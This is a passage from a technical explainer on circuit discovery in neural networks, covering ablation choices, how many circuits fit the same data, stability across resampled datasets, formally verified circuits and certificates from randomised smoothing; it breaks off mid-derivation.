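Q has a similar limitation, because it uses resampling. When KL under zero ablation disagrees with Q, the experiment doesn't show which of the two altered settings better reflects how the model normally works. The known circuits in the ten InterpBench models give some reason to trust resampling, since they agreed with their full models on 97% to 100% of test answers. But the published docstring circuit agreed on only 34%.

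A completely undistorted test is impossible. If the excluded components kept their activations from the full model, every circuit would match the model exactly, even one with no components. A test therefore has to replace those activations, which always changes the conditions in which the retained components operate.

In the notation from earlier, h(x) stands for the excluded components' normal activations and r(x) for their replacements. A search that minimises KL divergence looks for the circuit with the smallest average of

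KL( f(x | h(x)) ‖ f(x | r(x)) )

The researcher chooses r before the search starts. The search then finds components that agree with the full model when their other inputs come from r, but these components may not agree with it under a different r. For example, the edge-pruning circuit for indirect objects was found using resampling. Its faithfulness score is 1.002 under resampling and 1.486 under mean ablation.

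A held-out set does not reveal distortion from the ablation if it uses the same ablation as the search. With their large held-out set, Bhaskar and colleagues can measure the average score very precisely, but only for the replacements they chose. Scoring the finished circuit under several ablations is a further check that takes little compute, and some of the certificates discussed later cover a whole range of replacement values. If the scores differ, the researcher still has to decide which ablation fits the question, as with the token positions in the compiled transformer.

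## Can several different circuits fit the same data?

Many different circuits can get the same score on the same inputs, even a perfect score, so the score gives no reason to prefer one of them as a description of the model. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with the data under stated assumptions. Similarly, an explanation is non-identifiable if another explanation that contradicts it meets the same criteria. Circuits that meet the same criteria may behave alike on new inputs, or they may differ.

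### Seven circuits that fit five rows

One example is a model with three inputs, A, B and C, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when at least two inputs are 1, using three components. Component AB outputs 1 when A and B are both 1, AC when A and C are both 1, and BC when B and C are both 1. The model outputs 1 if any component does. A circuit keeps some of the components and zero-ablates the rest.

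The truth table has eight rows. Suppose the sample contains the five rows in which none, one or all of the inputs are 1.

| Inputs A, B, C | In the sample | Full model | Only AB kept | Only AC kept | Only BC kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 100, 010, 001 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | no | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | no | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

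All three circuits match the model on every sampled row, but each is wrong on two of the three missing rows. They are the same size, so a preference for small circuits does not help to choose between them. The three circuits that keep two components also fit the sample, as does the full model, which makes seven in total. ACDC would cut the first two components it tested and keep the last, so the order of testing would determine which circuit it returned.

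More data solves the problem in this case, because only the full model fits all eight rows. In a real network, several circuits may fit even when the sample includes every possible input.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and kept those that always gave the right answer. Apart from random noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so the test covered the whole truth table, yet 85 circuits passed.

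A circuit specifies which parts matter, but not what they compute. Méloux and colleagues therefore also searched for interpretations, which assign a logic gate such as AND or OR to every neuron in the circuit:

1. Start with the two inputs, whose values are already 0 or 1.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, look for a cutoff that turns its activation into 0 or 1 so that a logic gate describes how the result depends on the neurons feeding it.
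3. If several gates fit, continue with each as a separate interpretation. If none fits, abandon the interpretation.
4. Repeat until the output neuron has a gate.

The 85 circuits had 535.8 interpretations each on average, or about 45,500 in total.

In another network of the same size, the activation of one neuron in the second hidden layer is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when both are 0, and highest when exactly one is 1. If the cutoff is between the top two levels, the neuron computes XOR, and the output neuron copies it. If the cutoff is between the bottom two, the same neuron only detects whether at least one input is 0. In that interpretation, a different neuron computes the opposite of XOR, and the output neuron inverts it. Both interpretations give the right output for all four inputs, but a different neuron determines the output in each.

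Some of the other interpretations of that circuit hardly differ. In one, a neuron is the OR of the two neurons feeding it, and in another it is a copy of one of them. These gates give different results only for a combination of values that can't occur, because it would require both inputs to be 1 and 0 at once. The total of 45,500 therefore probably overstates the number of substantially different explanations.

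Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that carry their intermediate values. They tested each candidate by copying its activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. This test is stricter than observation alone because it intervenes on the network. They found 159 ways to map the algorithms onto the network's neurons that passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

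The median number of interpretations rose from 38 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 for those with five, and no network had exactly one. These are undercounts, because the researchers considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

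Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, so they searched only its last few layers, which have three neurons or fewer each. They found 3,209 circuits there that fit. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

All these circuits agree with their network on the tested inputs, so a researcher who publishes one of the 85 circuits can't use its perfect score to favor it over the other 84 as an explanation. The circuits may also give different answers on other inputs. The XOR network accepts any two numbers, and the criterion doesn't require the circuits to agree on an input such as 0.5 and 0.5.

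Méloux and colleagues point out that, from a pragmatic standpoint, several explanations can be acceptable if each lets people predict or control the model. For predicting the model's behavior on new inputs, this works as long as the accepted circuits make the same predictions.

### How much the circuit changes with the data

In language models, researchers cannot list every circuit that fits, but they can repeat a search under slightly different conditions and compare the results. In their later study of variance, Méloux and colleagues did this with EAP and its variants on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were indirect object identification, greater-than and subject-verb agreement.

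The table averages their results over the models and tasks. Overlap is again the share of edges two circuits have in common, and circuit error is the share of prompts on which a circuit gives a different answer from the full model.

| What changed between searches | Overlap between circuits | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
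| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Resampling the same data changes the circuit more than collecting new data, probably because resampling draws prompts with replacement. This repeats some prompts and omits about 37% of them on average, so each search has fewer distinct prompts to learn from. The low error for paraphrases may be misleading, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. That task had errors of about 75% in the instruction-tuned Llama model, so leaving it out probably lowered the average.

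The choice of settings made an even larger difference. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two variants of EAP-IG returned circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size explains part of this low overlap, which would be only 0.36 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. The two circuits had almost equal errors, 0.19 and 0.20. On the indirect-object task, circuits of six and nine edges shared one edge, and both had an error of 0.69.

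Errors this large limit what the study shows about good circuits. If a circuit gives a different answer from the model on 69% of prompts, its edges may be mostly noise, and the next search would then select different ones. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this kind of instability from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. More prompts or better estimates might remove some of the instability, as might keeping only the edges that most searches on resampled datasets select.

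They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. This standard covers only which edges are in the circuit. Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether circuits with different edges also behave differently.

### Same computation or different behaviour?

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that structurally different circuits can carry out the same computation. They ran ACDC three times for each condition, with newly sampled prompts each time, and compared the resulting circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for the same condition. Yet across the five models, circuits were about as accurate on another run's test prompts as on their own, with the ratio of the two accuracies between 0.990 and 1.017.

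Redundancy in the model could explain why several circuits fit the same data. Suppose a model copies a word through two paths, either of which is enough. Cutting the first path changes the output by less than ACDC's threshold, so ACDC removes that path and keeps the second, which is now essential. On another sample, the effect of cutting the first path may be slightly larger and exceed the threshold, so ACDC keeps the first path and removes the second. The two circuits then have different edges but make the same predictions.

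Edge scores support this account. Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked the edges by EAP-IG and found that 59% to 84% of those specific to one condition scored too low to be included in a circuit of the same size. Edges shared by all conditions scored well above the cutoff. The circuits therefore differ mostly in edges that barely made it in or that a different method would have rejected.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about a different set of circuits. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documents explaining how their systems work, and Mahale asks whether two competent analysts would file compatible accounts. Mahale studies indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, varying seven choices an analyst has to make, such as the ablation method, the evaluation metric and the sample of prompts. Of 15,840 combinations,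 7,561 produced a circuit.

The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of how many components it uses and which layers most of them are in. These statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers. When Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the statements still differed in 27.1% of pairs. The figure for random circuits of matched sizes was 38.2%, so the searches agree on the layers more often than chance, but not reliably.

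Mahale recognises that these differences might be harmless if the circuits all behave alike, and therefore also compared their behaviour on individual prompts. Two circuits agree on a prompt if both get it right or both get it wrong. The average agreement was 60.3%. Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

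Kappa is 1 if two circuits always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected from their accuracies. Observed agreement of 60.3% and chance agreement of 59.7% give κ = (0.603 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) = 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 Small |
| Main task | Copying a word | Indirect object identification |
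| What changed | Word frequency and sampled prompts | Seven choices in the analysis |
| Circuits | 75 | 7,561 results, 3,218 of them distinct |
| Overlap of edges | 0.37 to 0.79 (averages) | 0.04 (median) |
| Agreement on individual prompts | 78% to 93% in the four larger models | 60% |

### Where the two studies conflict

Bayat Makou and colleagues call circuits interchangeable if they keep their average accuracy when tested on each other's prompts, whereas Mahale requires them to be right and wrong on the same prompts. If two circuits are each right on 95% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they have the same average accuracy, but one is right and the other wrong on 2 · 0.95 · 0.05 = 9.5% of prompts, and kappa is zero.

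The agreement of 78% to 93% in the Pythia models is about what unrelated errors would produce, so it contradicts Mahale's result less than it seems to. ACDC's circuits in these models were right on 88% to 96% of prompts on average. If their errors were unrelated, two circuits that are each right 88% of the time would agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of prompts, and two that are each right 96% of the time would agree on 92%. Individual pairs may agree more often than this, but the range itself is no evidence that the circuits make the same mistakes.

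The best evidence in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* for a single mechanism comes from a test of the full model. Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the model's internal state at the end of one prompt into a run on another prompt with more common or rarer words. In the four larger models, the output then followed the copied state at least 94% of the time. This supports the view that the model treats common and rare words alike, but it does not show that every circuit from the search matches the model equally well on each prompt.

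Mahale's result has weaknesses. A third of the 7,561 circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right on about 51% of prompts, which is close to guessing between two names. Guesses have a kappa near zero whatever mechanism the model uses. About half of the circuits came from a metric called comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much performance falls when the circuit is removed, so a circuit can do well on it without working by itself.

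Poor circuits do not fully explain the low agreement, since kappa was at most 0.047 at every size, including sizes where accuracy reached 95%. But the settings also included five random seeds, which select different prompts. If Mahale paired the verdicts of circuits tested on different prompts, kappa would be near zero even for identical circuits, and Mahale does not explain how the verdicts were paired. The circuits may also have run under different ablations, which can change a circuit's answers. A better test would compare only circuits that match the full model well, using the same prompts and the same ablation.

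The conclusions about explanations are easier to reconcile. Bayat Makou and colleagues advise against treating a single circuit as the model's unique mechanism, and Mahale's contradictory statements about layers support that advice. Mahale's study covers one model and one task, and a planned repetition on Pythia-160M had not been run when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### What different edges predict about new inputs

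Different edges are weak evidence that two circuits behave differently. Within each Pythia model, Bayat Makou and colleagues found almost no correlation between how many edges two circuits shared and how well they transferred. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different word frequencies had an average overlap of only 0.37, yet the edges specific to one condition helped the others almost as much. In the small transformers trained to follow two separate rules, circuits for different rules also had a low overlap, 0.21, but the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. Circuits with similar edges may also behave differently, because a single missing edge may carry the response to a rare trigger.

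Different answers are much stronger evidence. If two circuits disagree on a prompt, at most one of them can match the full model there. Over any set of prompts, this gives

error of circuit 1 + error of circuit 2 ≥ share of prompts on which they disagree

If two circuits disagree on 20% of a new set of prompts, at least one of them departs from the model on 10% or more, however well both matched it on the discovery set. Agreement between two circuits doesn't show that either matches the model, since both can be wrong on the same input. In the three-input example, the circuit that keeps only AB and the circuit that keeps only AC both output 0 on row 011, where the model outputs 1.

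Knowing where the circuits disagree also helps in choosing new test inputs. Testing the five sampled rows again rules out none of the seven circuits, because they all agree on those rows. Adding row 110 rules out the three circuits without AB, and adding 101 and 011 as well leaves only the full model.

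## Can a match be proved for every input near the data?

Testing a circuit on more inputs can expose its errors, but some inputs always remain untested. A verifier is software that checks a whole region of infinitely many inputs at once. Hadad and colleagues used one to find circuits in small image networks and prove that each circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the full model's throughout a region. Each region contains one image and every version of it with tiny changes to the pixels. Finding and certifying one circuit took between about three and ninety minutes in their main experiments.

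### How a verifier covers a region

A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a description of forbidden outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the set produces a forbidden output. It proves this, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time without an answer.

Most verifiers that scale beyond tiny networks use bound propagation. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) describes its simplest form. The verifier gives each input an interval of possible values and computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each neuron's output. If the final intervals exclude every forbidden output, the proof is complete.

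Suppose a network with one input x outputs 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. For any x from 0.85 to 0.95, the first neuron outputs between 0.85 and 0.95. The second neuron's input lies between −0.15 and −0.05, so its output is 0. The network's output must therefore lie between 1.7 and 1.9.

The method is sound because the intervals include every possible value, but incomplete because they may also include impossible ones. Das and colleagues explain that most of this excess comes from unstable neurons, whose input interval crosses zero. Such an interval doesn't determine whether the neuron is on or off, so the verifier has to allow for both, and the excess builds up from layer to layer.

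Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a verifier that reduces the slack by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. This preserves some of the relations between neurons. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as a neuron being on or off, and bounds each case separately.

### Two kinds of certificate

In both definitions, as before, f(x | a) is the output on x with the excluded components fixed at activations a, and f(x | h(x)) is the full model's output.

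An input-robust circuit stays within the tolerance δ for every input near the data:

|f(z | a) − f(z | h(z))| ≤ δ, for every z within ε of a data point

Here the replacement values a are the same for every z, and Hadad and colleagues set them to zero. An image is "within ε" of a data point if no pixel differs by more than ε, and the set of such images is called a ball of radius ε.

A patching-robust circuit stays within the tolerance for a whole range of replacement values (patching is another word for ablation):

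|f(x | h(z)) − f(x | h(x))| ≤ δ, for every data point x and every z in a region

The circuit's input now stays at the data point, and the replacement values can be any set that the excluded components produce together when the full model runs on some input z in the region. This partly answers the objection that a circuit's score depends on an arbitrary choice of replacement values.

This test becomes harder to pass as z is allowed to move further from x, since any circuit passes when z equals x. In the experiments, z stayed within a small ball around x, so the replacements came from an image almost identical to the one the circuit was processing. Resampling normally uses a prompt with a different answer, which is a much larger change.

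### Putting both networks into one query

A verifier normally checks one network, but these definitions compare two, so Hadad and colleagues join the full model and a copy of the circuit into one network, which they call a siamese encoding. Both halves receive the same input, and the circuit's half has constants in place of the excluded components. With ten classes, the combined network has 20 outputs, the model's ten logits followed by the circuit's. An output is forbidden if the two logits for the correct class differ by more than δ.

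In the small example, suppose the circuit keeps the first neuron and replaces the second with zero, so that it outputs 2·ReLU(x). At the data point 0.9, the model and the circuit both output 1.8. Within a radius of 0.05, both outputs lie between 1.7 and 1.9. If the verifier treats these intervals as unrelated, the outputs could differ by 0.2, so it cannot prove a tolerance of 0.1, although the true difference is zero. Linear bounds can prove it, because both outputs equal 2x in this region and the difference cancels. Splitting the region at 0.9 also works, because the interval bounds then limit the difference to 0.1 in each half.

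No proof exists for a radius of 0.2, because at x = 1.1 the second neuron is on, and the model outputs 2.5 while the circuit outputs 2.2.

The query for replacement values uses a combined network with two inputs. The full model runs on z, which can be any point in the ball, while the circuit runs on a fixed input x. Connections copy the activations of excluded components from the model's run into the circuit's run. The verifier then compares the circuit's output with the full model's output on x, computed beforehand. A version with three branches lets the input and the replacements vary at the same time.

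### A search that requires a proof for each cut

The search works like ACDC but tries to cut whole components instead of single edges. It makes a cut permanent if the remaining circuit passes a test. Hadad and colleagues ran the search with each of two tests. The sampling test checks that the circuit stays within the tolerance on a few images. The provable test uses the verifier to check that it does so throughout the balls around those images, so every circuit accepted under this test has a certificate, including the final one.

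Each query had a time limit of 45 seconds. A query that runs out of time gives no proof, so the search has to keep the component. A certified circuit may therefore include components only because the verifier could not finish in time.

The search needs one test per component, and each test took about 18 to 41 seconds on average on the four networks. The sampling search finished in under a third of a second.

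### How small is the certified circuit?

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal, and illustrate them with a network that has two binary inputs, A and B, and six components. Component v1 outputs B, v2 and v3 both output A, v4 and v5 both output A XOR B, and v6 always outputs 0. The network XORs the six outputs. Equal values cancel, so the result is always B. Removing a component means replacing its output with 0.

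| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | v1 to v6 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the match | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the match | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No matching circuit has fewer components | v1 |

Hadad and colleagues use v1 to v5 as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but it is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five breaks the match. The full network is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal, because removing v6 doesn't break the match.

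On this network, a search from v6 back to v1 removes only v6. It returns five components when one would be enough, because adding a component to a matching circuit can break the match. For example, v1 alone outputs B, but v1 and v2 together output A XOR B.

A test is monotonic if any circuit containing a passing circuit also passes. With such a test, the greedy search always returns a subset-minimal circuit, meaning one that contains no smaller passing circuit. If it did contain one, it would have a component that the smaller circuit lacks. When the search tried to cut that component, the remaining circuit still contained the smaller one, so it would have passed and the search would have removed the component.

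Hadad and colleagues prove that a test requiring both kinds of robustness is monotonic if the replacement region contains the input region and the activations are closed under concatenation. Closure under concatenation means that if one input produces certain activations in one set of components, and a second input produces certain activations in another set, then some single input in the region produces both.

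The second condition is very restrictive. In an ordinary layered network, the first layer's activations determine the second's, so researchers can't freely combine the first layer's activations from one image with the second layer's from another. Taken literally, the condition holds only if the later layers do not vary over the region. The proof of minimality therefore applies to an idealised case, but the certificates of agreement do not depend on the condition.

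Monotonicity also gives a lower bound on circuit size. Suppose replacing components a and b together breaks the full model, and so does replacing b and c. Every passing circuit must then contain a or b, and also b or c. Component b alone meets both conditions, so the bound is one component. With many such groups, the bound is the size of the smallest set that includes a member of each group. On 50 MNIST images, Hadad and colleagues tested groups of up to three neurons, which took thousands of queries per image. No certified circuit was smaller than its bound, and some matched it.

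### Certified circuits against sampled ones

The experiments used four networks:

- MNIST: a network that classifies handwritten digits, with 34 neurons as its components.
- CIFAR-10: a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, with 72 filters (pattern detectors that scan the image).
- GTSRB: a network that recognises German traffic signs, with 48 filters.
- TaxiNet: a network that estimates a control value from synthetic runway images, with eight filters.

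Each circuit came from a batch of three test images that the full model handled correctly. In the classification tasks, all three images were of the same class. There were 129 batches for GTSRB and 100 for each of the others. After each search, the verifier checked the circuit over the balls. The table shows how many of the sampled circuits it certified.

| Network | Radius ε | Tolerance δ | Sampled circuits certified | Average size, sampled | Average size, provable | Average time, provable |
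|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.0 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 0.010 | 2.0 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 0.001 | 5.0 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 0.005 | 0.92 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

The search accepts only certified circuits, so all the provable circuits are certified. On CIFAR-10, requiring certification raised the average search time from 0.23 to 2,971 seconds, but added fewer than three filters to the circuits on average. On MNIST, the provable circuits contained nearly all the neurons in the sampled circuits, plus about four others.

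The low rates for sampled circuits do not show how badly those circuits fail, because a circuit that exceeds the tolerance by 0.01 counts the same as one that exceeds it by 5. The sampling search keeps cutting as long as the difference stays within the tolerance, so it tends to stop close to the limit. If a circuit differs from the model by 1.95 on one of its three images and the tolerance is 2, an increase of 0.06 is enough to fail the check. A fairer comparison would search on samples with a stricter tolerance and then check the circuit at the original one.

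Timeouts hardly affect these rates. Hadad and colleagues left out the sampled circuits on which the verifier timed out, which were 5% of the TaxiNet circuits and less than 2% of the others.

In the classification tasks, the certificate also covers only one number per image, the logit of the correct class. Suppose the full model gives the correct digit a logit of 8 and a wrong digit 5, while the circuit gives them 7 and 9. The correct digit's logit differs by only 1, which is within the tolerance, but the circuit picks the wrong digit. The certificate therefore sets no limit on the KL divergence.

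Hadad and colleagues also tried a stricter measure on MNIST, requiring every logit to stay within 4 of the model's. This limits the KL divergence to 8 nats, which is not far below the 8.83 measured on the worst matched pair for the indirect object circuit. Under this measure, certified circuits needed an average of 28.1 of the 34 neurons, and only 6.0% of the sampled circuits passed.

### Certifying the replacement values

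For patching robustness, Hadad and colleagues compared against circuits that the same search found using zero or mean ablation. They then checked these circuits against every replacement value the ball could produce.

| Network | Radius ε | Tolerance δ | Zero-ablation circuits certified | Mean-ablation circuits certified | Provable circuits, average size | Average time, provable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
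| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.6 of 72 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 0.010 | 0.5 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 17.0 of 34 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2.0 | 38.0% | 40.5% | 34.3 of 48 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 0.010 | 0.92 | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.4 of 8 | 176 s |

Timeouts matter more here. On CIFAR-10, the verifier left 31% of the batches undecided even with a limit of 120 seconds for the final check, and the reported rates exclude them. Counting all the undecided zero-ablation circuits as failures would lower the rate from 46.4% to 32%, and counting them all as successes would raise it to 63%.

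With a radius of 0.005, the provable circuits for MNIST averaged 11.3 neurons, compared with 20.0 for the circuits found with zero ablation. More neurons can be removed because activations from a nearly identical image are a milder replacement than zeros. With a radius of 0.05, the provable circuits averaged 23.2 neurons, more than with zero ablation.

If the radius is small enough, even an empty circuit can pass the test. This happened in one MNIST run when Hadad and colleagues let both the input and the replacements vary, and they excluded it from the results. An empty circuit outputs whatever the full model outputs on the replacement image. It passed because the correct digit's logit varied by no more than the tolerance of 2 between any two images in these small regions. Passing the test therefore does not by itself show that a circuit contains the parts responsible for a behaviour.

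### What lies outside the balls

The balls are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an ordinary image file stores them in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. The CIFAR-10 radius of 0.015 lets each pixel change by up to three steps, and the MNIST radius by up to two. The GTSRB radius for input changes is a quarter of one step, so the ball around a stored photograph contains no other image that the file format could store.

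Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the side can turn black pixels white. That changes a pixel's value by up to 1, a hundred times the MNIST radius, so the shifted digit is outside the ball. A digit in someone else's handwriting is outside it too. Each certificate covers only the inputs close to three images, and the rest of the class is left to ordinary testing.

Certifying a match over a larger ball of inputs around each data point leads to a larger circuit. On MNIST, when the radius rose from 0.005 to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. On TaxiNet, a radius of 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of the eight filters in the circuit, so the certificate is nearly trivial. Part of the growth may come from queries that the verifier could not finish.

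Text has no obvious equivalent of a small pixel change. A language model turns each token into a vector, and a verifier can let that vector vary within a ball, but almost none of the points in the ball correspond to a token. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* by Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) presents such balls as reassurance against attacks that swap words for synonyms, but the guarantee covers only synonyms whose vectors fall within the certified radius. A short list of prompts, such as the 1,280 over which *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks a circuit, can be checked without a ball.

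A ball around the token vectors would also miss the failures described earlier, such as the indirect object circuit's errors when an extra sentence repeats a name. Adding a sentence changes the number of tokens, so the new prompt isn't in any ball around the old one.

### Why the cost grows so quickly

One reason certified circuits take a lot of computation is that, for ReLU networks, it is NP-hard to determine exactly whether a circuit matches the model on every input in a region. Every known exact method has a running time that can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

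The other difficulty is the number of possible circuits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of the search for a circuit are intractable even in multi-layer perceptrons, and that accepting an approximate answer often does not help. These results are for the worst case, so the search may be much easier in a particular trained network. But no general method can be guaranteed to find the smallest circuit quickly unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is wrong.

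Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is much easier. The method arranges the components in a list and tries removing the first half. If the remaining circuit passes the test, the method tries removing more of the list, and otherwise less, halving the range of possible stopping points each time. It stops where removing the next component would break the match. For the 72 filters of the CIFAR-10 network, this takes seven tests, compared with 72 for the greedy search. In the MNIST experiments, it finished fastest but returned larger circuits.

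The greedy search would take about 15 days to test the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small, even if each query took 41 seconds, as on CIFAR-10. Each query would be far harder, because GPT-2 Small has about 124 million weights, compared with 10,479 in the MNIST network. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that certified circuit discovery works only on small models for now, because verification is hard to scale to modern transformers.

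### Progress on transformers in 2026

Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as at a very early stage. The main obstacle is attention. An attention head compares a vector from the current token, the query, with a vector from each earlier token, the key, by multiplying their entries. It turns the resulting scores into weights with the softmax function and uses the weights to average information from those tokens. When the input varies, both factors in each product vary, and linear bounds fit such products poorly.

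Suppose that x and y both lie between 0 and 2. Then xy is at most 2x and at most 2y. At x = 0.5 and y = 1.5, the product is 0.75 and the bounds are 1 and 3. Earlier verifiers always used the same bound. Using the smaller bound at each point is tighter, but the result is no longer linear, and tracking both bounds through every product makes the number of cases grow exponentially. Liu and colleagues express the choice with a ReLU, since the smaller of two numbers a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b), and then apply existing methods for bounding ReLUs. Their method gave tighter results on most of 1,400 tasks with ten sentiment classifiers, including versions of the small language model TinyBERT.

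*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) improves the bounds for the softmax step. It shows that, given an interval for each score, the lowest possible weighted average occurs when every score is at one end of its interval. With 16 tokens there are 65,536 such combinations, but only 17 need checking.

They tested this on small attention models that classify images, counting the correctly classified images for which the verifier could prove that the answer stays the same throughout the ball. For telling 0 from 1 with 16 tokens and a radius of 0.03, the rate rose from 20.3% with an older verifier to 77.8%. With all ten digits and the same radius, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. The answer may also stay the same for images that the verifier could not certify, since its bounds may be too loose.

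*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that the difficulty comes from the products of queries and keys. If the query and the keys can all vary within boxes, finding the worst case for a single head is NP-hard even with two tokens. If the query is fixed, the exact worst case is quick to compute. It is also quick to compute over a listed set of token substitutions, even if the query changes. Such a set suits text better than a ball around the input does.

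Ataei also tested certificates on every attention head of GPT-2 Small. They were typically four to twenty times tighter than those from CROWN, an earlier bound propagation method. But each certificate covers only one head and small changes to its input vectors. A certificate for the indirect object circuit would have to carry bounds through twelve layers of both the model and the circuit, and account for how the two outputs vary together, as in the example with 2x above.

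## Can a circuit be proved stable when the dataset changes?

Researchers can prove that a circuit's most consistent components would survive a few changes to the discovery set, but this does not prove that the circuit matches the full model. The certificates in the previous section fix the circuit and vary its input. But the circuit also depends on the examples used to find it, and Méloux and colleagues found that resampling those examples can replace many of its edges. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee about the search that covers every way of adding, removing or replacing up to r examples in the discovery set.

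### Voting over thinned datasets

The method builds on randomised smoothing, which gives guarantees for a classifier that might otherwise change its answer after a tiny change to the input. Researchers run the classifier on many randomly altered copies of the input and return the most common answer. A small change to the input has little effect on the mix of altered copies, so the share of copies given each answer can change only slightly.

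Anani and colleagues combine two versions of this idea. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) applies it to malware detectors, which read a program file as a sequence of bytes, by deleting bytes at random. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) applies it to models that label every pixel of an image, for example as road or car. The researchers held a separate vote for each pixel and abstained where no label won by a wide enough margin.

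For circuits, the discovery set corresponds to the program file, and each component corresponds to a pixel that can be labeled in or out.

1. Choose a search method, a deletion probability p_del, and a threshold τ between 0.5 and 1.
2. Delete each example in the discovery set with probability p_del, independently of the others.
3. Run the search on the remaining examples and record which components it selects.
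4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often each component is selected.
5. Certify a component in if the counts show that the search selects it with a probability above τ. Certify it out if they show that the search omits it with a probability above τ. Otherwise abstain.
6. Build the circuit from the components certified in. Those certified out and those with an abstention are both excluded.

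With τ = 0.95 and 1,000 runs, a component that the search selects 990 times is certified as in the circuit, and one selected 4 times is certified as out. The method abstains on one selected 700 times. A separate, earlier batch of runs determines whether to test each component for "in" or "out", so no run is used both to choose the test and to carry it out.

Anani and colleagues searched for a circuit in an image classifier on 1,000 subsets of the data in 2.4 seconds. One search took about a second, so repeating it 1,000 times would have taken 17 minutes. Their search scores each image separately and then combines the scores, so they computed the scores once and reused them for every subset. ACDC would not allow this shortcut, because it tests each edge in a circuit that depends on its earlier cuts.

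### How many edits the vote can survive

The edit distance between two datasets is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of single examples that turns one into the other. Replacing two images and adding a third gives a distance of 3. The new examples can be anything, including mislabelled images or random noise. Edit distance is defined for sequences, so Anani and colleagues put the examples in an arbitrary order, which doesn't affect a search that averages over them.

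Let μ be the probability that the search selects a particular component after the random deletions. Huang and colleagues prove that after r edits to the original data, this probability is still at least

μ − 1 + p_del^r

If someone replaces r of the examples, a run deletes all r of them with probability p_del^r. The search then gets the same data as before the replacement, so it selects the same components. In the worst case, the search no longer selects the component in any of the other runs, so μ can fall by at most 1 − p_del^r.

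A component keeps its majority if the result is at least 0.5. Since a component certified in has a μ above τ, solving for r gives the certified radius, the number of edits that the certificate covers:

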